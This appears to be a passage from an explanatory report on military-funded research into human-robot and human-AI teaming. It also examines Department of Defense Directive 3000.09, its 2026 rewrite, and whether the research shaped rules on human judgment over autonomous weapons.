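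Several groups treated the robot as an outsider, which the researchers call "othering". After the robot recovered from a technical failure and offered to help, a member of Group 4 told it to "just sit there and look pretty", and the others laughed. Yet Group 4 was the only group that solved both rooms. One group is weak evidence, but its success suggests that a team can do well without accepting a robot as a full member.

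In Group 3, the robot announced "I found something" while it was still moving slowly towards a block. The group could have got on with other tasks, but they watched the robot and repeated their instructions until it brought the block to the table. Ramaraj and colleagues interpreted this as distrust. It also looks like a gap in the group's team model, because they couldn't tell from the robot's words or movements what it would do next. By contrast, when Group 1 asked the robot to push a box, they enjoyed its flat "No" and learned something true about its abilities.

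People also divided the work in ways nobody had assigned. Leaders emerged in some groups, and Haripriyan describes others who became "robot managers" or "robot mediators". Participants simplified their questions so that the robot could answer yes or no, and one freed an item stuck in its gripper. In these examples, people did most of the adapting. If one member of a three-person team has to manage the robot, the team may not save any labour by having it take over a job.

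A hidden person controlled Stretch's speech and behaviour within set limits, a common technique called "Wizard of Oz". The experiment can therefore show how people respond to a robot that seems to take initiative, but not whether software could judge the right moment to do so. It also did little to answer the Navy's question of how teams learn to work together over weeks or months, because the whole session lasted two hours. Ramaraj and colleagues planned to analyse later whether behaviour changed during the session.

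The experiment also did not compare teams with a robot to teams without one. Other researchers have made that comparison, with mixed results. In the escape rooms studied in *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents*, all-human teams tended to finish all the tasks more often than teams with an artificial agent, but they were slower and made more errors. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How do robots impact search and rescue teamwork* describes a study that recorded brain activity in search and rescue teams. Leaders who worked with robots put more time and attention into collaboration, but this did not improve their team's performance.

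### People and programs defending a network

The Army's cyber project faces a problem similar to the medic's, but with an opponent. An analyst and a bot see different parts of the network, and the attacker benefits if neither knows what the other has missed. Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon, the project's specialist in decision-making, had studied this kind of conflict before the award. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) describes the CyberWar game she created with Noam Ben-Asher, in which simulated agents learn from experience how to act. Each agent has assets to protect and a level of technical skill, called power, and both influence its decisions. All the players are programs, so the game models cyber war but does not test teams of humans and machines.

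Gonzalez has since turned to complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either would alone. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) cites two of her recent papers on the idea, including a framework for human-AI teams that make decisions. Demonstrating complementarity requires comparing the team with both the unaided analyst and the unaided bot, but many experiments include only one of these comparisons.

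*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment with most of the necessary parts, although nothing ties it to the Army award. Four kinds of defender protect the same six-node network for 40 rounds against the same automated attacker, a program trained by trial and error:

- people who see only the rewards they earn;
- people who also see forecasts of how the game is likely to develop;
- an automated defender;
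- an automated defender that uses the same theory as the forecasts.

The study uses cognitive hierarchy theory, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Comparing people who have forecasts with people who don't isolates the value of the forecasts. Comparing people who have forecasts with the automated defenders tests whether it is worth keeping a person in the loop. People receive forecasts, but no machine builds a model of the person, so this is closer to advice than to a shared mental model.

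The experiment also addresses the problem that average scores can hide a decline. A hypothetical defender who protects 90% of the data in the first 20 rounds and 50% in the last 20 has the same average as one who protects 70% throughout. But the first defender has probably faced an attacker who learned, and will probably do badly in round 41. An Army study of teams under attack would need to report the two halves separately.

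### Measuring what a team shares

The most direct way to measure a shared model is to give both parties the same question and count how often their answers match. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) did this with a simulated Mars landing in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. (Divya Srivastava of Georgia Tech is not the Srivastava on Riek's team.) Participants judged whether a proposed landing was safe, saw the computer's judgment, and then made the final decision. Some first reviewed satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle, while others saw only the proposed trajectory, as users of an opaque system might.

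The study had two phases with 90 participants each. The computer's assessment of the trajectory was always right in the first phase and right 60% of the time in the second. People who saw the background information first made better initial and final judgments, and were better at telling when the computer would be wrong. This is evidence that a person who has to check a machine's advice should get a chance to understand the situation before seeing the advice.

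The experiment is weaker evidence about shared models. The computer was a script with fixed answers, so the measure could show agreement even though the machine had no model. Agreement was also not always good, because in the second phase someone who agreed with the computer about every trajectory would have been wrong 40% of the time.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) comes closer to measuring what the medic knows about the robot. Participants in a surveillance game learned about an AI agent in different ways, such as reading a document about it or training alongside it. They then answered questions about what it would do in particular situations, such as whether it would make a detour. Because these questions have right answers, they are a better measure than asking people whether they feel they understand the agent. However, the study does not test how well the agent can predict the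 person.

Questionnaires remain common. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (2026) includes one that adapts transactive memory to generative AI and covers topics such as how well the AI seems to think and remember. Such answers record a person's beliefs about the AI, which may be false.

A single measurement also goes out of date. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which team members build a common understanding and act on it, then have to rebuild it when the situation changes and their views diverge. They base this framework on two studies of working teams and their own experience. They have not yet tested it on new cases, but other findings they cite are consistent with it. One 2026 study found that giving AI agents files of background information raised costs and did not generally improve their success. Another, from 2024, found that language models did less than people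 to check that both sides of a conversation had understood each other. If the robot sends its new map to the medic's tablet, the medic can look up the blocked corridor but may not have noticed it.

### Whether machines should be teammates

Much of this research rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Teams do better when their members share mental models.
2. Machines can hold such models.
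3. Designers should therefore build machines as teammates that share them.

The claim about teams is well supported for human teams. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that shared models often strongly affect performance. Good teamwork may also partly produce shared models, since people who work well together have more chances to learn how their colleagues think. The evidence is thin for teams that include machines. Srivastava and colleagues found few studies that tried to quantify the effect, and the one they describe in most detail relied on people's own ratings. A study of intensive-care teams, summarised in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking*, found that an AI diagnostic agent helped only teams that were already among the better performers to produce new hypotheses and speak up.

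The disagreement over whether machines can hold their half of a shared mental model is partly about what the words mean. Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that autonomous systems cannot develop shared awareness with people. They reason that these systems lack a range of responses to match the variety of situations they meet, can't reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no equivalent of pain and pleasure to alert them when things go badly. Two of the three authors work at the Naval Postgraduate School, so this doubt exists inside the Navy too.

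Their case is conceptual, and part of it is already outdated, because current language models can reason about what would have happened otherwise. The point about pain may be true, but it is not clear why it should matter to the medic, who needs a robot that reliably warns about the corridor, whether or not it can suffer. The point about variety is the most serious of the three. Kolb and Feigh's robot could track a person's beliefs in a kitchen with a known list of ingredients, but nobody has listed all the ways a building can collapse.

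The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true, because a machine can model a person's knowledge without being a teammate, just as a good reference book can account for what its readers won't know. Calling a machine a teammate also creates expectations. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023) reports that critics would rather call a robot a tool if it lacks the abilities that teamwork requires, and agrees with them that robots could not yet meet people's high expectations in unpredictable, high-stakes situations. A medic who thinks of the robot as a colleague may assume that it would report a casualty who has stopped breathing, even if its software only maps rooms.

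*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) objects on political grounds that human-machine teaming requires autonomous machines and so helps to justify further automation of weapons. It also criticises a DARPA research call that treated social skill as a matter of aligning mental models inside a simulation. That call was not a MURI topic, but the criticism applies to any project that tests teamwork only in settings where its designers have decided in advance what can go wrong.

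Team researchers reply that the work has a social side even when designers ignore it. In *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams*, Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024) want AI that can monitor a team's structure and cohesion, and people who can fit agents into their own models of teamwork. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) sets a stricter condition, defining a machine as part of a team only if the people see it as a full member. The escape room experiment supports the milder view. Some participants took on managing the robot or mediating with it, and Group 3 watched it instead of doing other tasks, even while they laughed at it. The experiment counts against the stricter definition, which would imply that Group 4 succeeded without being a human-robot team.

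The best reply may be to keep the engineering and drop the teammate metaphor. Lindley and colleagues point to coactive design, in which designers consider whether people and machines that depend on each other can observe, predict and direct one another. The medic needs to be able to do all three with the robot, and can do so without regarding it as a colleague. Most current systems are more limited. According to *AI as Collaborative Partner*, much research still has people supervise agents that follow orders, with tasks that run in parallel or in a simple sequence.

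This would also help clarify responsibility, which the word "teammate" tends to blur. Suppose the robot's map wrongly shows the east corridor as clear, the medic sends the stretcher crew that way, and the ceiling falls. If "the team" made the decision, it is hard to say who should answer for it, and the robot can't be held responsible. An investigator would need to know what the map showed, whether the medic could have checked it, and who had the authority to choose the route.

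## Human judgment over the use of force, and what the research contributed

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what its commanders and operators must be able to do with it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revision in January 2023.

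Directive 3000.09 is policy, so it binds the whole department until someone with the authority changes it, but it leaves most of the practical detail to doctrine and training. Doctrine tells forces how to operate, and the armed forces publish it separately. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has to publish joint doctrine for autonomous weapons, and each service has to develop tactics and training for its own systems. Research on how people supervise machines could therefore influence the directive, doctrine or training, and a finding too detailed for a directive might suit a training manual.

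### What the standard requires

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" by the people who command and operate them. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it explains how to get approval for one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the department's counter-drone office who wrongly believed in 2021 that the policy required a human to authorise every engagement.

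People can exercise the required judgment well before an attack. Before a weapon enters development, senior officials check that its design allows for human judgment in "planning and employment", which would include a commander's choice of where and when to switch it on, and against what targets. This flexibility is useful because the crew of a ship under attack from dozens of missiles would have no time to approve each interception. But nobody can say how little judgment is too little. The directive's glossary defines "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 text.

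The supporting requirements are more specific:

- The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. It must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- The services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment. Operators and commanders must understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.
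- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After the first round of operational testing, any change to the system requires appropriate further tests.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, they must verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Experiments with human operators could provide this evidence, but the directive sets no measure or passing score. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

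Outsiders cannot easily see how strictly the department applies any of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the reviews.

### Approval without judgment

A person can take part in every decision without exercising any judgment. As an invented example, suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, that 5 of them are wrong, and that an operator must approve or reject each one. The results depend on how the operator chooses:

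| What the operator does | Wrong recommendations caught | Good recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 5 at random | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average |
| Rejects all 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Rejects the 10 that look most doubtful, 4 of which are wrong | 4 | 6 |

Let L be the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation and g the harm from blocking a good one. Rejecting a recommendation at random then gains 0.05L − 0.95g on average, which is positive only if L is more than 19 times g. In that case, every further rejection gains the same amount on average, so the operator should reject all 100. If L is less than 19 times g, the operator should approve all 100.

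An operator who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones therefore has no reason to reject only some of them. The only useful decision is whether to use the system at all, and a commander could make that decision in advance. The operator in the last row gains 4L − 6g, which beats approving everything when L is more than 1.5 times g and beats rejecting everything when L is less than 89 times g.

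Research on calibrated trust is about how to get operators to act like the one in the last row. An operator who knows only that the system is right 95% of the time can't tell which five recommendations are wrong. Operators also need information about each case, like the background that some participants in the simulated Mars landings reviewed before they saw the computer's answer.

The directive's interface rules do not require this kind of information. A display could correctly show that a weapon is working and what it will do next without giving the operator any reason to doubt a particular target. The training rules come closer to requiring it, since an operator who understands a system's limitations has some idea of when to doubt it.

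An operator who catches no errors may still be useful, for example by shutting the system down after an obvious malfunction. The operator also gives an investigator someone to hold responsible, though it seems unfair to blame a person for errors they could not have detected.

The directive also has the weakest requirements where this problem is most likely to arise. If software finds and prioritises targets but an operator makes the selection, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. It would formally stay in that category even if the operator approved all 100 recommendations. The directive does not cover advisory software that is not part of a weapon system.

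Two proposals aim to close this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A House committee's plan would instead require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

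### The ethical principles and the 2026 rewrite

The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow five ethical principles that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its methods and data.
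- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it misbehaves.

These principles apply to weapons as long as the 2023 text remains in force, but the department may not keep them. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A lawfulness requirement could be less strict than the principles, since a weapon might be legal even if its operators understood little about how it chose its targets.

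President Trump then ordered a rewrite of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have been publicly reported by early December, though the department may have issued one without publicity.

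The memorandum mentions neither the ethical principles nor "appropriate levels of human judgment". It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and for weapons policy that respects the chain of command. Some of the old substance could survive under these new terms. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the old "governable". But an operator can respect the chain of command without exercising judgment, as the one who approves all 100 recommendations does.

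Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the speed of the policy rewrite. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, and that an enemy might trigger such incidents by manipulating systems the military had fielded too quickly.

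The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a draft law that includes the judgment standard, which would prevent the department from dropping it on its own. As Liang describes the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It also calls for records of how systems select targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses, which the department could use to begin checking how often operators catch a system's errors. When Liang wrote about the draft in the summer, its passage through Congress was uncertain. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The department had also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds.

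The department is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will need doctrine and trained operators. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should reach an initial operating capability by October 2027. The memo's first deadline, 4 December 2026, covered instructions to the services on robotics career fields. The command's approved mission is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. If operators then have to supervise many more machines, they will have less time to judge each recommendation.

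### Whether MURI research influenced the rules

Research from the 2021 and 2022 MURI rounds could not have led to the judgment standard, which the Department of Defense (2012) had already adopted. It is also unlikely to have influenced the 2023 revision. Laurel Riek's Navy-funded team had only recently won its grant, and its members' experiments on trust and escape rooms came out in 2024 or later. The revision also changed little, and a Department of Defense official called it "a clarification, not a major change". Earlier MURI grants could in principle have influenced the 2012 text, because the programme is much older than the directive.

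The projects' subject matter also limits the claim. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, which would include the network-defence bots in the Army's project, or to unarmed platforms, such as Riek's emergency-room robots. Lessons from either project would have to carry over to weapons its researchers did not study.

The best evidence that MURI research influenced policy or doctrine would be a citation, and the directive contains none. It relies on the law of war, treaties, rules of engagement, and the department's own directives, instructions, standards and strategies. But it cites no academic research at all, so the missing citation is only weak evidence against MURI's influence in particular. Doctrine and technical manuals would be a fairer place to look, and anyone who claims that MURI research shaped the rules should be able to name a passage in one of them.

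Adoption in a test standard or training course would be almost as convincing. This could happen in several places, because the directive makes one office responsible for standards in developmental testing, another for operational testing and a third for training policy. Such a standard might use the method from the approval example and count the errors that trained operators catch. The directive doesn't mention trust or calibration, and its testing section covers how the system behaves, not how well operators judge it.

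People can also carry research into an institution. Ericka Rovira is the obvious candidate. She belongs to Riek's team, co-wrote the grocery-shelf experiment and works at the US Military Academy, which educates future Army officers. If she taught cadets to recognise the conditions in which a machine is likely to fail, the research could affect practice without appearing in a policy. But her membership of the team shows only that this is possible, and a course syllabus would be much better evidence that it happened.

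Researchers have less direct access to the reviews of new weapons. The working group that supports those reviews consists of federal employees and active-duty service members who represent offices such as the general counsel and the testing office. Professors at civilian universities cannot join, and the Military Academy is not represented. Researchers may reach the reviews more easily through the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees research priorities for autonomy in weapons and helps decide which weapons may enter development.

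Shared vocabulary is the weakest evidence that the research influenced the directive. The directive calls for transparent feedback and for operators who know a system's limitations, and both would fit in the literature on trust. But the 2012 version already listed "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of accidents, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time, and Lee and See had recommended designing for appropriate trust in 2004. Researchers may even have taken the vocabulary from the military, because military offices write the MURI topics.

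### Other routes, and the case for slow influence

A MURI team can fulfil its grant by publishing papers. Other kinds of research have a shorter path to policy. The services' own laboratories can work on the systems their forces will use. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, addresses its recommendations to the people in the department who can act on them.

The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming is a possible link between the academic research and the directive. The Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the report, which reviewed academic research for military readers. It came out early enough to inform the directive's 2023 revision but too early to include the later results from Riek's team, and the Army's cyber project had barely begun. Findings from older MURI grants could have reached the directive through the report, but a citation in the report would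 show only that the research reached the National Academies. It would take further evidence to show that the report changed the directive, which does not cite it.

A defender of basic research could reply that it does not aim at a specific product, so its influence should not be judged by whether it leads to a policy within five years. Findings spread through review articles, students and later applied projects, and the name of the original grant gets lost along the way. The officials who wrote the training rules may have picked up an idea from automation research without knowing who first tested it or who funded the work.

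It is plausible that MURI research influenced the directive indirectly, and much research probably does affect policy this way. But the same claim would be equally plausible for any other programme that has funded work on people and machines, so it gives no reason to credit MURI. It is also hard to test, because it explains in advance why evidence is missing. The directive shows no direct link to MURI research, and nobody has to accept the claim of indirect influence without a traceable example.

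The 2026 rewrite and the yearly reviews after it are the first revisions that could use results from the two recent rounds. One useful change would be to require developers to plant known errors among a system's recommendations before fielding it, then report how many errors trained operators caught and how many good recommendations they blocked.
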